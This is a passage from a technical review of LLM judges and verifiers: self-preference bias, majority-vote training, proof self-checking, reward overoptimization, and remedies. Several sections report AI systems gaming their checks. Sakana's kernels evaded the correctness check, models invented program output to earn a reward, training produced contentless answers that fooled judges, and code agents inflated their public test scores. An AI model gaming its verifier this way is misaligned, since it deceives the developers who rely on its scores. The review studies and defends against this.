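Questions with known answers make that separation possible. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions were mathematics problems from MATH-500, programming problems from MBPP+ and multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without being told which model wrote which answer, and could declare a tie.

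Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. They preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 55% of comparisons. When it did so and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was correct, it preferred its own 86% of the time. These two results are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one correct answer, and the judge wrote 95 of the correct ones. If it prefers its own answer in 93 of those 95 pairs and in four of the other five, 96% of its self-preferences are justified, yet it misses 80% of its own errors. The share of errors it misses matters more when searching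 on hard problems, where most of the candidates may be wrong.

Judges preferred their own wrong answer to another model's correct one less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The table gives the share of MATH-500 cases in which they made this mistake.

| Judge | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning model built on the same base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 23% | 15% |
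| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 56% | 35% |

The reasoning models in the last column judged their own answers, not those of the ordinary models, so the columns don't compare verdicts on the same mistakes. The improvement was also smaller on MMLU, where the share for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48% with only a verdict to 41% with reasoning and 40% for the reasoning model. Reasoning may help more when the judge can work out the answer than when it lacks a fact.

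### Bias or a hard question?

A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, not because it favours itself. In that case, it might accept the same mistake from any source. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with a control. Whenever the judge's answer was worse than a competing one, they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor. They measured how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own inferior answer than for the replacement.

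Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained. These are some of the individual results, with the middle column calculated by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Chance of voting for its own inferior answer | Chance of voting for another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54% | 34% | 20 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-500 | 28% | 30% | −2 points |
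| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62% | 43% | 19 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65% | 42% | 23 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47% | 70% | −23 points |

Some models, especially the larger Qwen models, therefore did show self-preference, but earlier studies had greatly overstated it. On MATH-500, the excess was statistically significant for only two of 11 judges. The Qwen2.5-72B result on that benchmark is based on 20 wrong answers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

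The last row concerns the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues studied. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries, which seems to reverse the original finding. However, the replacements came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which may have written better summaries than GPT-4 even where both lost to the same competitor. Which summaries counted as better also depended on the judgment of another language model, GPT-5. The control is more convincing in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong.

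Roytburg and colleagues found less benefit from reasoning than Chen and colleagues had. On MATH-500, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9 to 19 points when the judge reasoned first, and for Qwen2.5-14B it rose from −3 to 18. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from −5 to −7. The two conditions covered different numbers of wrong answers, so these changes are only rough estimates. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably correct self-preference, even if it often makes a judge more accurate.

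### Shared blind spots

The control also shows how often judges vote for wrong answers they didn't write. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave other models' wrong answers a 34% chance of beating a correct one. A judge is likely to have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones on questions it answers wrong itself, which are the questions where a self-judging search needs accurate judgments.

For example, a generator might solve a problem on 30% of its attempts, and a judge might accept 95% of the correct candidates. If the judge shares many of the generator's blind spots, it might also accept 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it would then accept 285 correct and 420 wrong, so about 40% of the accepted candidates would be correct. A different judge that accepts the same 285 correct candidates but only 30% of the wrong ones would let through 210 wrong candidates, raising that share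 to about 58%.

Asking the same judge again may or may not help. Suppose a candidate must now pass five checks, and the judge rejects correct candidates at random, so that 77% of them pass all five. There are two extreme possibilities for the wrong ones:

| Why the judge accepts 60% of wrong candidates | Wrong candidates that pass five checks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 60% chance of missing any error on each check | 8% | 81% |
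| It always misses the same 60% of errors | 60% | 36% |

In the second case, the extra checks make precision slightly worse, because they reject some correct candidates without rejecting any more wrong ones. A real judge falls between these extremes. A developer can find out where by running the judge several times on candidates known to be wrong and counting how many pass every time.

Roytburg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether a judge favors its own specific mistake. They repeated their analysis using only replacement answers that matched the judge's wrong answer. The results were similar, though less certain, which suggests that the difficulty of the question matters more than agreement on a specific wrong answer. If so, a second model that does poorly on the same questions will be little better as a judge, which would fit Kohli's finding that strong models from different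 companies make many of the same errors.

### Revising without outside feedback

In self-revision, a model looks for mistakes in its own answers and tries to fix them. This can lower accuracy even when the model corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, then reviews all its answers, correcting 15% of the wrong ones and changing 10% of the right ones to wrong. It fixes 45 answers and spoils 70, so accuracy drops from 70% to 67.5%. If both rates stay the same, further rounds bring accuracy down towards 60%.

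With p as the share of answers that are right, b as the share of wrong answers the model corrects and a as the share of right answers it spoils, a round of revision helps only if

b(1 − p) > ap.

A reliable outside check, such as a good test suite, can identify correct answers so that the model leaves them alone. That brings *a* close to zero, and revision can then only help. Without such a check, the model has to judge which answers need work, and it often accepts wrong ones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that when a model was asked to write a mathematical proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

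In writing and other work with no right answer, a judge's score can drift away from real quality. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite Pan and colleagues (2024) as an early demonstration of this in LLM judges and report a new case. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a judge that scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The score climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version, with GPT-5.2 choosing the better story, improved early and then stopped rising.

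Training can push this drift further than a few rounds of revision would. But Motwani and colleagues also found a way to keep the model improving with itself as the judge. They froze a copy of the original model and had it compare pairs of stories instead of scoring each one. They started with a single criterion and added another every 100 training steps. Each new criterion counted for half of the reward, which gave the model less time to exploit any one criterion.

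With this method, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the original in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for training on the fixed list. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The frozen judge was no better at writing than the model it started from, so recognising a better story must have been easier for it than writing one.

The same advantage appeared in best-of-N without training. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories for a prompt and chose one by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen stories better than single attempts more than half the time, even with only two candidates. The win rate rose with the number of candidates and was higher for Qwen3-8B.

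### Learning from the majority answer

A model can also judge its own outputs by majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning, it answers a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains on that label. Nobody has to supply the right answer, but when the most common answer is wrong, the model trains on a wrong label.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the errors in these labels into two kinds. In the first, the model usually gives the right answer but a small sample happens to favour a wrong one, and taking more samples fixes the error. In the second, the model's most probable answer is wrong, so taking more samples makes the label more likely to be wrong.

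Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one less than half the time, with probability 1/2 − γ. Wang and colleagues prove that the majority of m answers is then wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²), which approaches 1 as m grows. They also point out that you can't tell a strong but wrong majority from a correct one by looking at the votes alone.

Wrong majorities become more common as questions get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of questions from AIME 2024, a harder competition. According to the paper, training then rewards answers that match the wrong label and gives nothing to correct ones, so the wrong answer's majority grows in the next round.

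Training on majority labels can still work surprisingly well at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose ten attempts produce the same wrong answer three times, the right answer twice and five other wrong answers once each. The label is wrong, so the three matching answers are wrongly rewarded and the two right ones receive nothing. But the other five correctly receive nothing, so half of the rewards are right. That share rises as the wrong answers become more varied.

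In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Longer training on larger sets of problems has gone less well. In one case in the survey, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. In another study, three models' average single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose, even though together they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that had been out of reach. They had become more consistent on problems they could already solve, but had stopped solving some that they used to solve only occasionally. Those occasional successes are valuable to a search that draws many candidates.

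### When self-checking worked

The best evidence for self-judging comes from mathematical proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The same model wrote, checked and chose among the proofs, and human experts graded the final results.

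Shao and colleagues trained a model to check proofs, because models trained only to reach correct final answers often approved obviously flawed proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right low score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts also supplied its training examples. After they added the meta-verifier's assessment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate.

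They then trained the generator to assess its own proofs honestly, with the reward

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis.

For example, if a proof deserves 0 and the model gives it 1, the model's reward is 0. If the model gives it 0 and explains the flaws correctly, the reward is 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1. The reward is therefore always higher for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it.

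For the hardest problems, the search started with 64 proofs, and the model checked each one 64 times, writing a report each time. Each round kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its reports, favouring those that had found problems. The model then wrote a new proof from each proof-report pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 checks.

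Even if each check misses a flaw 90% of the time, all 64 checks will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier wrongly objected to correct proofs just 5% of the time, fewer than 4% of them would pass all 64. For at least half to pass, the rate of false objections must be about 1% or lower. Training the verifier not to report nonexistent flaws was therefore important for this kind of search. The proofs of the fully solved problems did pass all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

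The model's improvement drew on outside information, since mathematicians' judgements entered the system at several points. In the last two rounds of training, however, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled new proofs without human help, which was possible because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

Prompting alone can also make self-checking effective. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 without further training. The model writes a solution and improves it. It is then prompted separately to grade the solution strictly, listing errors and gaps without repairing them. The model can review this list to remove false alarms before it revises the solution. The process repeats, and a solution is accepted only after passing five checks in a row.

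With each of the three models, the method solved five of the six IMO problems. In an independent evaluation by MathArena, the same models each wrote 32 solutions per problem, picked one themselves, and scored between 21% and 38%. MathArena later tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

The checks don't account for all of this gain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro usually used up its reasoning budget on the first attempt and got a new one with each further step. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but they report that in their experience it seldom missed a serious error, and that running it a few more times would probably catch one it had missed. If that is right, the verifier's mistakes were mostly random oversights, which repeated checks can correct. Proofs may suit this approach better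 than most work, because each step has to follow from earlier ones and a grader can point to the exact step that doesn't.

### Precautions

There is stronger evidence for using a more capable judge than for the common advice to use one from another model family. Roytburg and colleagues found little sign that judges favour their own family, since leaving models from the judge's family out of the control group hardly changed the results. A judge from another family helps only if it makes different mistakes, which developers can check by giving both judges the same wrong candidates. Chen and colleagues recommend first testing how well a prospective judge solves the task itself, because this predicted how accurately it judged answers on all three of their benchmarks.

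Hiding authorship has no drawback, and the label-swapping experiment suggests that names can sway some judges. But it removes only part of the problem. Many of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested preferred their own wrong answers even without knowing who had written them. Rewriting the candidates also disguises their style, but it can introduce errors, and there may be no bias to remove. On reading-comprehension questions, two of the three judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested showed no excess preference for their own answers.

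A reference answer addresses blind spots more directly, because the judge no longer has to solve the question. References can also help indirectly when there is no single right answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical questions in which a model wrote the grading criteria. Training with criteria based on reference answers led to a score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for criteria written without them.

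An outside check can help even if it covers only some of the work. *TRUER* (2026) warns that a separate verifier can learn the generator's mistakes if its training labels come from the generator's own majority answers. Gupta and Joshi report better results when the check comes from a source other than the generator. In one study, the system rewarded a majority answer only if Lean could verify a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, close to the 35.56 it reached when trained with known correct answers. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse in accuracy when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

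The outside check can help even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, only 25% to 39% of the answers that the verifier accepted were correct, but giving accepted answers extra weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer six times, one wrong answer nine times and 17 other wrong answers once each. The verifier accepts five of the six right answers, three of the nine and eight of the 17, so only 31% of what it accepts is correct. If an accepted answer counts as five votes and a rejected answer counts as one, the right answer beats the most common wrong one by 26 to 21. Discarding rejected answers entirely made results worse in that study, probably because the verifier rejected all the correct answers on some problems.

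## When the search learns the verifier's mistakes

Best-of-N draws its candidates independently, but revision, evolutionary search and training feed the score back, so candidates that scored well shape what the generator writes next. If the generator can reproduce a mistake that the verifier accepts, the mistake spreads to later candidates.

Suppose an evolutionary search starts with 1,000 programs, 100 of them correct, and the verifier accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 100 correct and 45 wrong programs. The search fills the next generation with copies of these 145, so about 690 of the new programs are correct and 310 are wrong.

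If the verifier errs at random, it accepts only about 16 of the 310 wrong copies, and 98% of the programs it accepts are now correct. But if it accepted the original 45 wrong programs because of a feature they share, such as an input that no test covers, it accepts all 310 copies, and 31% of accepted programs are wrong however long the search runs. A real search also alters programs as it copies them. If the alterations break half of the correct programs in each generation but never remove the shared feature, the correct share of accepted programs falls from 69% to 22% in three generations.

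A generator can exploit a verifier's error only if it can produce an output that triggers the error. Gupta and Joshi describe a training study in which weak tests for certain problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly rewarded outputs did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model had not learned a trick that it could use more and more often.

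### Measuring selection pressure

Even without feedback, increasing N makes selection more strongly favor whatever the verifier overrates. The usual measure of this selection pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the distribution of selected candidates from the generator's distribution.

Let u be the share of the generator's candidates that score lower than a given one. For a random candidate, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its probability density is 1. For the best of N, the density is N u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, taken over the selected candidates:

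∫ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| Candidates, N | Selection pressure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats |
| 1,024 | 5.93 nats |

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. It depends only on N, so it measures how strong the selection is but not whether the selection does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a verifier does no harm if it overrates every candidate equally.

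### When quality falls as the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard account of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers that scored highly on a smaller model, or trained a language model to produce such answers, and measured how the gold score changed.

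At first both scores rose. Under stronger pressure, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the selection pressure, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its prediction on searches of up to 60,000.

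The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If the peak comes at 64 candidates, the formula predicts that 1,024 candidates still give 87% of the peak gain, and that the gain falls to zero only at about 890,000. The decline in best-of-N can therefore be slow. Training followed a different formula, gain = d(α − β log d), and needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve the model and to make it worse. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't carry the same risk in search as in training.

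Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A candidate that scores one point higher is then half a point better on average, so stronger selection still raises average quality, but only half as much as it raises the score. For quality to fall, the verifier's errors must be concentrated among the highest-scoring candidates, as with the earlier verifier that gave its top score mostly to one kind of wrong answer.

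Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall in a search with known correct answers. They sampled up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for each GSM8K problem and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. It also rose and then fell with two other reward models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

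*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that a decline occurs on some datasets but not on others.

More training data for the verifier lets a search apply more selection pressure, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the selection pressure, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Pressure beyond about log M therefore adds no gain and risks a decline. Since K is close to log N in a large best-of-N search, ten times as many comparisons can justify at most about ten times as many candidates.

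### Random and exploitable errors in training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding them to a perfect verifier. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the right answer is always known. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of questions correctly. The table shows their accuracy afterwards.

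| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
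| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The training method samples four answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the verifier's errors are random, correct answers still score higher on average, by t − f, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, this difference is half what it would be with a perfect verifier, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. Egashira and colleagues describe the result as a delay, although OLMo3-7B was still well behind at the end of training when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers.

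Rewarding the word "Certainly" caused a plateau. The model learned to start its answers with the word and still got most of the arithmetic right. Once all four answers to a question contained it, they received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more from them.

Rewarding the word "python" caused a collapse in accuracy because, when the model used the word, it wrote a short program and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. Each reward for the word also reinforced the made-up output, until almost no answer was right.

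To test this explanation more widely, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase. Phrases that were common from the start and appeared mostly in wrong answers tended to cause collapse, while those that appeared mostly in correct answers caused a plateau. Rare phrases linked to wrong answers did little harm, because the model used them less as it improved.

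The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, training reached a plateau. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of wrongly accepted answers but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low. An exploit also has to work reliably to disrupt training. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

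False rejections were less dangerous, even when one verifier rejected every answer in English and so at first rewarded almost no correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The experiments all used one simple task and artificial errors, but the main pattern also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

Larger studies of random errors mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi report one in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

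### A better judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found that a judge can become more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using a rule-based checker to grade its answers and a language model with access to the reference answer to reconsider those the checker rejected.

With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second judge, the trained model's best average across six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on labelled examples. On answers the rules had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

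Training with the improved judge went worse. After about 450 steps, the judge's reward rose sharply, but the reward from GPT-4o, the trusted check, did not. Near the end of training, the trusted reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%. The model had learned to give answers with no content, which the judge accepted.

This weakness is common in judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In a separate test with 13 kinds of deceptive or empty answers, some kinds fooled some of these judges more than half the time. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but size alone didn't solve the problem. Discriminative judges, which are trained to give only a verdict, were much more robust. When Huang and colleagues trained a model using a discriminative judge with 3 billion parameters, the judge's reward stayed within 0.004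 of the trusted reward throughout, and the accuracy of the model being trained didn't collapse.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge also accepted many answers with no content in the separate test, but the model in training never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't capable enough to find it. If so, a judge that isn't exploited in one training run may still be exploited by a stronger generator.

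### False speedups in evolutionary search

The AI CUDA Engineer, announced by the Japanese company Sakana AI on 20 February 2025, is a well-known case of an evolutionary search exploiting its verifier. It used language models to write CUDA kernels (programs that run on graphics processors) and searched for faster ones. Each prompt included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered by speed.

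Sakana advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. But the technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported a median speedup of only 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch, with speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

Within days, outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed speedups. A flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted the flaw, said the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised. Sakana had caught some cheating before the announcement and discarded those results, but it missed the rest.

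The correction came that September in a second paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times excluding tasks with known loopholes. Some of the false speedups had reached 50 to 120 times. These averages come from a newer system, so they don't directly correct the median of 1.52, but they show how much a minority of flawed tasks can inflate an average.

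The second paper also introduced a stricter test system, which runs each kernel on varied inputs and starting values and measures its speed in several ways. With these tests, the search still found real speedups of up to 2.5 times.

The problem extends beyond one company's system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested three leading models that repeatedly revised code using scores from public tests, while hidden tests measured real improvement. The public score improved without real gain in 73.8% of the searches for faster kernels and 46.8% of the searches for better algorithms. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases may not involve a deliberate trick, since a program can also become too specialised to the public tests.

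### Warning signs

The clearest sign of exploitation is that the verifier's score rises while a trusted check's score does not. Huang and colleagues looked for this by comparing the verifier's reward with GPT-4o's on 1,000 training questions at each saved version of the model. Developers can make the same comparison during a search, using hidden tests or human review of a sample, as long as they never use the results to select candidates.

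Several other signs are cheaper to monitor, although none proves exploitation:

- The score jumps suddenly, as it did in Huang and colleagues' training run, or a result looks too good, like a hundredfold speedup.
- The verifier accepts nearly everything. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the false positive rate had risen to almost 100% by about step 50 when the verifier accepted approximate answers.
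- The candidates become alike. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of outputs had turned into the same contentless phrase.
- The score depends on the wording. In another study they cite, 43% of a model's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers.

The trusted check can fail too, especially if it resembles the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their real quality. Hidden tests or human reviewers are safer checks than a second judge of the same kind.

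### How well the remedies work

In best-of-N, the simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the top-scoring candidates on a separate set of problems with known answers and using the results to decide when to stop increasing N. On datasets where larger searches did worse, the stopping method in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* beat ordinary best-of-N and used much less computation.

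Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual candidates, since reward models tend to be least reliable on answers unlike their training data. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to the generator's typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the answer's score.

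| Selection method | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 candidates | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the dataset on which Yu and colleagues had trained the network. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty worked better without the reward model's scores than with them. The penalty can also rule out a correct answer just because it is unusual.

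Relying less on the highest score helps only a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The search picked an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. No setting of this method was best for both safety and task completion under every type of verifier error.

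*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested making the model criticise its own work during searches that revise code, at random moments or after a large jump in score. In some cases, this reduced the rate of false improvements in kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points. It gave no consistent benefit on the algorithm tasks, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

In training, a common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

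Occasional use of a trusted verifier works better against plateaus than against collapse. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on one training step in ten, models that would have stalled continued to improve. The researchers had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

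Repairing a verifier removes the known flaw but may leave others. Helff and colleagues removed one flaw by renaming the trains in their logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained judges to reject answers with no content, which they had accepted before. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges, but a new search for weaknesses still found text that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

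Developers can look for such weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches automatically for wrong answers that a verifier accepts. It found that even a simple search can reliably exploit realistic bugs, such as a verifier that reads only the first number in a response.

The evidence for remedies in training is still thin. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. No remedy has yet proved effective against both random and exploitable errors.

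## Choosing, combining and testing verifiers for a task

A developer can choose a verifier in five steps:

1. State what counts as a correct answer, and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.
2. Use the strictest check the task allows, and add others to cover its likely errors.
3. Measure the combined verifier on a pilot, a small set of candidates with known correctness.
4. Use the pilot to choose the number of candidates and the acceptance threshold.
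5. Once the search is in use, keep auditing a sample of its results against a trusted check.

### Deciding what counts as correct

A definition of correctness is clear enough when people who apply it separately reach the same verdicts. Before anyone writes a test or labels a candidate for the interval function, someone has to decide whether touching intervals should merge.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, shows how to check a definition and an LLM judge using the same human labels. Three people separately labelled 200 agent responses according to whether the agent had declined to act. All three agreed on 91.5%, so the definition left room for disagreement on the other 17. The judge differed from the majority on four responses, each time reporting a refusal where the majority saw none. On 80 new responses, it made that error once and missed one refusal.

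### Verifiers for six tasks

| Task | Suitable verifier | Likely error | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | Comparison with a reference answer, or a majority vote if there is none | Rejects a correct answer in another form, or follows a popular wrong answer | A model that rereads rejected answers, or substitution into the original problem |
| Formal proof | Lean | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement | A person who reads the statement and its definitions |
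| Code | Test execution | Accepts a program that fails on an untested input | New tests on inputs where candidates disagree, then code review |
| Translation | Several learned quality measures combined | Accepts a fluent translation with a wrong number or name | A rule that compares numbers and names, then a bilingual reader |
| Agent tasks | Code that inspects the final result, or an LLM judge with separate criteria | Accepts an attempt that looks successful in the log but failed | A hidden test or a person who inspects the result |
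| Open-ended writing | An LLM judge that compares pairs in both orders | Prefers longer or more familiar text | Readers who don't know which system wrote each text |

The strictest check may cover only part of the task. A rule can confirm that a translation keeps every number, but it can't check whether the sentences make sense, so it works better as a filter than as the only verifier. For an agent that books a meeting, code can check the calendar for the right entry. An LLM judge is needed only for what the calendar doesn't show, such as whether the agent's message to the other participants was polite.

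### Two ways to combine verifiers

A search can require every verifier to accept a candidate, or it can submit a candidate that any one of them accepts. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to accept lets through 81% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones, while requiring at least one lets through 99% of correct candidates and 19% of wrong ones.

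| Acceptance rule | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision when 50% are correct | Precision when 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 32% |
| Both must accept | 81% | 1% | 99% | 81% |
| Either may accept | 99% | 19% | 84% | 22% |

On hard tasks, requiring both verifiers to accept a candidate is far better, because most candidates are wrong. The gain depends on the verifiers making independent errors. If both accept the same wrong candidates, the false positive rate stays at 10%.

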